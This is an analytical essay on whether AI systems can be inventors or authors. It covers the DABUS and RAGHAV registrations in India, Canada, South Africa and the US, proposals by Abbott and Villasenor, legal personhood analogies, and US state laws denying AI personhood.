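Many countries would not patent a bare mathematical method, so suppose that a company claimed a machine that uses the method to plan cable networks. Under American law, the authors' statement is close to an admission that they did not conceive the central idea. Checking a proof resembles confirming that someone else's invention works, and choosing the problem does not help them much because every specialist already knew about it. Their best argument is that they simplified the algorithm. If the simplified algorithm has steps that the model's version lacked, and a claim covers only those steps, they may have conceived that claim. A German court would ask whether they significantly influenced the result, and the word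 "minimal" would count against them. Their prospects are best in Switzerland, because they understood the output and recognised its value, although they did not train the model.

The three are still the paper's authors in the ordinary academic sense, because academic authors vouch for their work and they did the checking needed to do so. An inventor does not have to vouch for anything but must have supplied the idea.

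Another November paper shows how hard it can be to divide the credit. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges that two OpenAI models helped develop some of the proofs and draft the text. A patent lawyer would need to know which proofs the models helped with, and which steps in them.

This candour fits the incentive model, because the researchers earn credit for a correct result and were apparently not counting on a patent. If they had sought a US patent, a rival could have quoted their statement about AI to challenge it.

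### Abbott's case for naming the machine

Abbott (2023) wants patent applicants to be able to say that an AI system made their invention without losing anything. In testimony in June 2023, he asked Congress to allow patents on AI-generated inventions, with the AI system named as the inventor and the system's owner as the default owner of the patent. Owners, programmers and users could agree on different ownership by contract.

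He expects more investment in inventive machines and less secrecy, two benefits that Thaler's side also put to the courts. He adds that companies could recover what they spend after the invention, such as the cost of testing a drug on patients. Applicants could also tell the truth about a machine's role, which would inform the public and stop people who only asked a machine for an answer from taking the same credit as real inventors.

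The argument about honesty holds for the catalyst. If naming the machine brings a secure patent worth 10 million, a false name brings no more and carries a risk. But this is true only if the label costs nothing, and another of Abbott's proposals would give it a cost. He would require applicants to disclose when AI contributed to the conception of an invention. The patent office would use these reports to judge whether AI had become the normal way to invent in a field and, if so, would make patents there harder to get. A company that files hundreds of applications would be helping to raise the standard for its own later ones. If it expected the label to cost it 0.2 million per invention and the chance of exposure was 1 per cent, it would still gain by concealing the AI's role.

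De Rassenfosse and colleagues give evidence that applicants respond to differences of this size. In 2000 the US Patent and Trademark Office began giving business-method patents a second review, and applicants started writing their applications to fall outside that category. They argue that applicants would do the same if the law gave AI inventions weaker patents, and even more so if it gave them none. Their example therefore also supports Abbott's complaint about the present rule. Hiding an AI's role should be easier than disguising a business method was, because an examiner can see what an invention does but not who thought of it.

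De Rassenfosse and colleagues are not fully convinced that patents are necessary to get machines to invent. A machine needs no incentive, and once it exists each further invention costs very little. Somebody has to pay to build the machine, but it is unclear whether they need patents on everything it produces, and at some point the reward becomes a windfall. They find Abbott's argument that patents encourage later investment in an invention stronger. Around 1980, companies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of the 28,000 patents that US federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of the federal patents whose title the government had let companies keep. The comparison probably overstates the effect of ownership, because companies had most reason to keep title to inventions that looked promising. De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that there is an "uneasy case" for patents on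 AI-generated inventions.

The argument about later investment does not apply to copyright, since bringing a picture to market costs almost nothing. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that raw AI output should stay free for everyone to use, because the machine needs no reward and the person prompting it does too little to deserve a monopoly. Protection would also create billions of copyrighted works whose owners nobody could identify.

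Villasenor (2023) would encourage investment without naming a machine as the inventor. He would treat AI as an extension of its user's mind, so that the user counts as having conceived whatever they produce together, and he thinks current American law already allows this. Companies would get their patents, and Congress would not have to act. But the public would not learn how the invention arose, and a user who typed one general question would be credited as the inventor, which Abbott opposes.

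Both proposals remove the legal reason to pay the chemist. Abbott sees this as an advantage because he thinks companies should choose whatever mix of people and AI invents best. Defenders of the human-only rule have to show that her involvement has some value the company doesn't consider. They could argue that human involvement provides wages, preserves skills, or keeps the AI system under control.

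### Contributing to the work and overseeing the system

Inventorship and authorship depend on what a person contributes. A person contributes to an invention by shaping what the patent claims, and to a picture by shaping how it looks. Overseeing an AI system involves watching what it does, understanding enough to notice when something goes wrong, and having the power to stop it. The rules give almost no weight to this oversight, except in Switzerland, which considers who recognised the result.

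Overseeing an AI system is separate from making the contribution that qualifies someone as an inventor or author. A chemist might spend a month writing a precise specification, then leave an AI system to run laboratory equipment unattended all weekend. She has a good claim to be the inventor of the resulting molecule, though she did not oversee the system. A colleague who reads every command before the equipment carries it out has overseen the system closely but has no claim to the molecule. At Google, engineers approve the AI-generated code. An engineer who reads a change and accepts it as it stands has helped with safety but is probably not its author under American copyright law.

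There are good reasons to think that contribution brings some oversight. Someone who has to alter the output must first read and understand it, and a company that pays for real contributions keeps experts on its staff who can recognise a strange result. A dated log of prompts, outputs and changes helps to prove who conceived an invention, and it would also help an investigator find out why a system did something harmful. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies both to require human review at every critical step and to document conception.

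This argument's weakness is that the company buys the cheapest contribution that the law accepts. For the catalyst, it pays 0.3 million for a chemist's ideas about one product. That money does not pay anyone to watch the system's other work, including failed searches and actions that never lead to a patent, where the system can do damage without affecting who counts as an inventor. The fear of lawsuits can even reduce oversight, because a company has a reason not to keep logs that might lose it a patent, and one that chooses secrecy shows its work to fewer outsiders.

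Human involvement is also a poor guide to how well people check the work. *Vibe Coding* reports data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the analytics firm Faros AI up to May 2026. Individual developers got more done with AI, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. This suggests that people who remain in the process can fall behind the volume of work, though the data come from software, not laboratories, and do not show that the reviewers were careless.

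Human contribution probably helps oversight most when one person works closely with one system on one problem, because shaping the result then takes much the same attention as watching the system. It helps least when a few people direct many agents at once. A company working this way could have a genuine human inventor for each invention even if nobody read most of what its agents did.

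## Whether AI systems' legal standing may drift

Courts in several countries have said that only a legislature could give a machine like DABUS legal standing. But the law also changes gradually through small steps, as offices and judges decide individual cases. Drift here means a change in an AI system's legal position that results from these steps and that no legislature chose. A parliament's vote to let AI systems own patents would not count as drift, even though the change would be large.

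The legal standing of AI systems could drift in three ways. Patent and copyright offices could list AI systems in official registers until the practice seems normal. Judges could give AI systems a status like that of companies, Hindu idols or rivers, which can be legal persons without being human. Or the law could require less and less of the human named as inventor or author, until people routinely put their names to work that machines did.

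### The registrations that name RAGHAV

Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, made the picture *Suryast* with an AI painting app called RAGHAV. He chose a photograph he had taken of a sunset, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number setting how strongly the app should apply the painting's style. He then applied to register the picture in India, the United States and Canada, and calls these applications "legal test cases".

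In India, Sahni applied to register two pictures. The Copyright Office refused the application that named RAGHAV as the only author, according to Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*. In November 2020 it registered the other picture, *Suryast*, with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors and Sahni as the owner. The Office later sent him a withdrawal notice asking about RAGHAV's legal status, as Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author* reported. Sahni replied that the Office had no power to review its own decision.

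Nothing more seems to have happened. SpicyIP's *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US* (2023) found the entry still listed three years after the registration. It was still public in mid-2025, according to CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, a court filing by a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. In *Who owns the machine's imagination?* (2026), Mishra writes that the Office removed RAGHAV and left Sahni as the sole author, but the other two accounts of the register contradict this.

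Sahni received a Canadian certificate on 1 December 2021, again with RAGHAV as co-author. The Canadian office issues certificates instantly to people who apply online, without examining their claims or seeing the work. When CIPPIC pointed out that one of the authors was a piece of software, the office declined to correct the entry and suggested getting legal advice. In July 2024, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to strike out or correct the entry.

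In Deeth Williams Wall's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, Sahni's lawyers describe a certificate as raising presumptions that an opponent can rebut, not as a pronouncement on works made with AI. They are right, so the entry is poor evidence that Canada accepts AI authors. The presumptions still help the owner, because anyone accused of copying *Suryast* would have to prove that it has no copyright, but they do not help RAGHAV, which cannot own anything.

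Lawyers outside the case have read much more into the entry. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *CIPO recognizes an AI as co-author in a copyright registration*, says the Canadian office recognised an AI author, although nobody there had considered the question. Lenczner Slaght's *2025 Snapshot* (2026) still reported in February that Canada "has recognized an AI tool as a co-author of a visual work", while noting the court challenge.

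The case may end without a ruling on AI. Canadian law lets "any interested person" apply to correct the register, and HPK (2026), a Canadian copyright blogger, says the clinic's claim to be an interested person appears to be unprecedented. If the judge rejects that claim, the entry could stay on the register, because no competitor has lost anything by it and so nobody else has much reason to go to court. In June 2026 the Federal Court let a trade association join the case, and Music Publishers Canada (2026) filed its arguments on 15 July. No judgment appears to have followed.

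Register entries naming an AI system have had little effect on what officials decide once they examine the question. The US Copyright Office, which examines applications, refused *Suryast*. South Africa's unexamined patent naming DABUS has not led any other patent office to accept a machine. The clearest example is India, where the office that had registered RAGHAV ruled in August 2026 that an AI system cannot be entered as an author. Sahni was one of Thaler's lawyers in that case.

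### Companies, idols and rivers

A legal person does not have to think, create or be alive. Legislatures let people form companies because a body that can own property, make contracts and outlast its members is useful in business. Indian courts treat a Hindu idol as the owner of property worshippers give to it, so that the gifts do not become the manager's own. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two guardians to act for it, as part of a settlement with Māori who had long claimed rights over it. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that voters in Everett, Washington, approved legal rights for the Snohomish River in November 2024.

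In each case, legal personhood solved a problem about who could hold property or go to court, and was not a reward for anything the company, idol or river had made. An AI system's skill at drawing or inventing is therefore not, by itself, the kind of reason for which personhood has been granted before. Giving an AI system this status would not solve an obvious problem either, since Thaler can own and defend any right the law allows in what DABUS produces.

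In the Indian copyright proceedings, Thaler's side at first compared DABUS to a company and a deity, but later dropped the comparison. According to the Indian Copyright Office, his side expressly accepted that DABUS is not a legal person and cannot own property, enforce or assign rights, or bear legal duties. It wanted DABUS named on the register only to record how the picture was made. Otherwise, it argued, Thaler would get full credit for a picture he might not have had the skill to make.

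One part of the company argument remained, which relied on the rule that a company can be the author of a film. Thaler's lawyers pointed out that the Copyright Act uses the word "person" both for film producers and for authorship of computer-generated works, and argued that a word should keep its meaning throughout a statute. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, agreed, but reasoned that "person" in the Act always means someone the law already recognises. A film company meets that test because another statute created it before the Copyright Act made it an author, but DABUS does not.

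Pandit rejected the comparison with idols for a similar reason, since a manager can only represent an idol that the law already recognises. He thought an administrative office should not create "a new class of technological juristic persons" by treating a machine as a person merely because a man is willing to speak for it.

Pandit also wrote that only Parliament could decide whether to extend legal personhood to AI, but Indian history does not quite support that. Judges, not Parliament, first recognised idols as legal persons. In 2017 the High Court of the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons, although the Supreme Court suspended the ruling a few months later. Pandit has good grounds for saying that he cannot extend personhood himself, but an Indian court has more freedom to do so.

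A court would probably not recognize an AI system as a legal person unless a party asked it to. Thaler's appeal in Delhi concerns whether DABUS can be an author, and ThePrint quotes one of his lawyers, Chirag Ahluwalia, describing the purpose of the litigation as "the recognition of AI as an author". Thaler's side has conceded that DABUS is not a legal person, which makes it hard for a judge to go further than authorship.

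An AI system could gain practical control over property without any change in its legal standing. If a company's owners let an AI system make all the company's decisions, the company would own the patents and the AI system would decide what to do with them. The owners could still replace the AI system, and many countries require a company to have human directors.

### A human name on a machine's work

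Several countries have been reducing the human contribution their law requires, for example in the German and Swiss rulings on DABUS, the US Patent Office's 2025 notice and the Indian order on Thaler's picture.

The Canadian case could add another example. In affidavits quoted by CIPPIC, Sahni concedes that a user "may not be able to control what image the RAGHAV will generate". Deeth Williams Wall write that he cannot claim to be the sole author of *Suryast*, but ask the judge to declare him the sole author if RAGHAV cannot be one. He made the same switch in the United States, where he dropped RAGHAV as an author after the Copyright Office's first objection and was still refused, according to Managing IP's *US Copyright Office’s latest AI ruling misses the mark*.

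The clinic says that Sahni contributed only ideas and that the picture is in the public domain. Sahni has a reasonable answer to part of this, because his photograph is his own expression. But the photograph does not give him a claim to the brushstrokes and colours, which he credits to the app. Music Publishers Canada wants judges to assess case by case the skill and judgment a person contributed, and to recognise only humans as authors.

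This is the most likely form of drift, because everyone involved finds it convenient. The applicant gets a right, the office gets a human name on the form, and the judge avoids ruling on machines. It also happens through small steps that no legislature votes on. But it changes the legal position of the human, not the AI system. A court that named Sahni the sole author would be treating RAGHAV as a tool, which would leave the app further from legal standing than its listing as co-author did.

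People signing for inventions they had little part in could still indirectly strengthen the case for recognizing AI systems as inventors. The more often it happens, the stranger the human-only rule looks, and the easier it becomes to argue that the law should acknowledge what everybody knows about AI's role. Ryan Abbott already argues along these lines, but he addresses Congress, and if Congress agreed with him, the law would change through an open decision rather than through drift.

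### From a name on a form to a right

The idea that a name on a form leads to rights for the machine depends on a chain of claims:

1. An office or court names an AI system as the originator of an invention or work.
2. The AI system is therefore the originator in law.
3. The originator is the first owner of the right.
4. Only a legal person can own anything.
5. So the AI system is a legal person.
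6. A legal person that can own one thing can go on to own others, make contracts and sue.

A few countries' official registers list an AI system as an inventor or author. This does not establish that AI systems can legally be inventors or authors there, because an entry can be wrong. The Canadian copyright office says that it cannot guarantee the authorship of anything on its register, and the South African patent office gave no reasons for accepting DABUS as an inventor.

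Claim 3, that the inventor or author owns the resulting right, is the ordinary starting rule, but every country has exceptions. In India, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work, though the writer is still the author. The entries that name a machine have so far also listed someone else as owner. The South African patent names DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner, and the Indian copyright entry for *Suryast* names RAGHAV as co-author and Sahni as owner. Naming a machine as inventor or author therefore need not give it property.

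Claim 4 holds in every country discussed here, and it allows the argument to run in reverse. If the originator must be the first owner and a machine cannot own things, then a machine cannot be the originator. Judges in Britain, Germany and Australia have reasoned in roughly this way, as has India's Registrar of Copyrights. A country that ties origination to ownership therefore has a reason not to name machines on the form, while one that loosens the tie can name a machine without giving it anything. In either kind of country, claim 5 would hold only if the courts separately decided that a machine can own things.

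Claim 6 is too strong as well, because legal persons differ in what they can do. Indian law recognises an idol as a legal person only for limited purposes, and a British company can own a patent but cannot be an inventor.

AI systems would not have to be recognized as inventors or authors to own property, because an owner does not have to be an originator. Companies own most patents, although British and American law does not recognize them as inventors. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons for some other purpose, such as paying compensation for damage they cause, they could buy patents and copyrights from humans, whether or not DABUS counts as an inventor.

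### Precedent and constituency

Naming a machine as an inventor or author does not logically entail giving it rights, but it could still lead to them. Laws also change because people get used to something or because somebody gains from changing them. Others may cite a machine's entry on a register as a precedent, and the entry may create a group of people with an interest in defending and extending it.

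There is some evidence that registering an AI as an author can create a misleading precedent. CIPPIC lists legal publications that present Canada as one of the first countries to register an AI author, and argues that this precedent is enough harm to justify its case. Even neutral mentions of AI can be reused in arguments about authorship. The Canadian Federal Court requires parties to declare when they have used AI to generate content in documents they file, and the country's Trademarks Opposition Board has a similar rule. Deeth Williams Wall argues that such rules recognise that the professional who files the document is not its sole author.

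That argument is weak. Someone who has to declare AI use gives the judge a reason to check the document but doesn't share credit for it with the AI. The lawyers themselves admit that the rules are about other things and that the professional may remain fully responsible for the contents. But the argument shows how a note meant only as information can later be used to support a claim about status. Pandit seems to have anticipated this, because he ruled that nobody can use the register's remarks column to give an AI system authorship, ownership or legal personality, directly or indirectly.

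A constituency for such drift is harder to find. The people behind the entries that name a machine are few and know one another. Sahni obtained the RAGHAV entries and is now Thaler's lead counsel in India, where Abbott has also appeared for Thaler. Their applications have been refused more often than accepted. The entries have also drawn opponents, including a law clinic and an association of music publishers.

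A larger constituency might come from people who care about AI systems for other reasons. Cody Maynard, a Republican state representative in Oklahoma, told reporters that people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. If many people came to think that AI systems have interests, they could easily point to a register that already listed some of them as authors. The register would then support a change that began for other reasons.

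### American states that rule it out

Some American legislatures have passed laws against AI personhood before any court could rule on it. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's and Utah's laws stop any government body from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee followed in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. According to FastDemocracy, which tracks state bills, the word "person" in the Tennessee Code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type. The bill its sponsors announced also excluded AI from "life" and "natural person", and the law firm Orrick still summarises the law in those broader terms.

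Other attempts have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law, and LegiList's *HB 3546* records no action after 21 April. In June Maynard told reporters that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Legislators have introduced bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. In September Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

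Patents and copyright play almost no part in the sponsors' explanations. Maynard wants to stop people using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots running for office and robots appointed as chief executives. In Washington, Everett's vote on the Snohomish River prompted the bill. A Republican legislator introduced it three months later to deny legal status to nonhuman things, and it lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of eleven categories.

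These laws rule out some arguments by analogy. A Tennessee judge can no longer decide that an AI system is a "person" under the state's code because a company is one. The laws don't affect who counts as an inventor or author, because federal law governs American patents and copyright. They also don't stop the threshold from falling, since that can happen without anyone calling the machine a person.

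Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that the laws permanently settle an open scientific question. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws expires or requires a review when the science changes. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding has changed materially.

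His objection fits the Ohio bill, which declares that AI systems are not conscious, better than it fits Tennessee's law, which only defines a word. A company is a legal person without being conscious, so a legislature can refuse to treat AI as a person without taking a view on whether it is conscious. "For good" is also too strong, because a later legislature can repeal the law. The laws prevent drift by requiring a vote to change AI's legal standing.

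The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law limiting who can be a legal person, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026. If the group wins, judges in Utah may regain some freedom to recognize animals, and perhaps later machines, as legal persons.

### What would count as evidence

Someone who expects drift and someone who doubts it can look at the same ruling and disagree about what it proves. The possible outcomes of the Canadian case show where they would agree:

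| Outcome | Someone who expects drift | Someone who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge declares RAGHAV a co-author | Strong evidence, because a court has considered the question | Some evidence, but RAGHAV still owns nothing |
| The judge makes Sahni the sole author | Evidence that the human requirement is becoming a formality | No evidence, because the app is only a tool |
| The judge rules that the clinic cannot sue | Evidence that wrong entries survive | No evidence, because nobody has decided anything about AI |
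| The judge strikes out the entry | Evidence against drift | Evidence against drift |

A Delhi ruling that DABUS may be registered as an author would be similar evidence to the first of these, but stronger, because it would overturn a reasoned decision rather than confirm an automatic certificate. It would also be evidence if a court relied on another country's register entry as a reason for its own decision, but no court appears to have done so yet.

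Both sides should accept a right that works against a machine's owner as proof that AI systems' legal standing has changed. So far, the machine's owner or user has requested every entry naming a machine, and the entry has served that person's purposes. That would change if a court appointed a guardian for an AI system and let the guardian demand, against a company's wishes, that the company name the system as the inventor or pay it. The Whanganui River's guardians can act for the river in a roughly similar way. Nobody has tried this for an AI system, and Thaler's lawyers have told the Indian patent office that DABUS has no rights to enforce.
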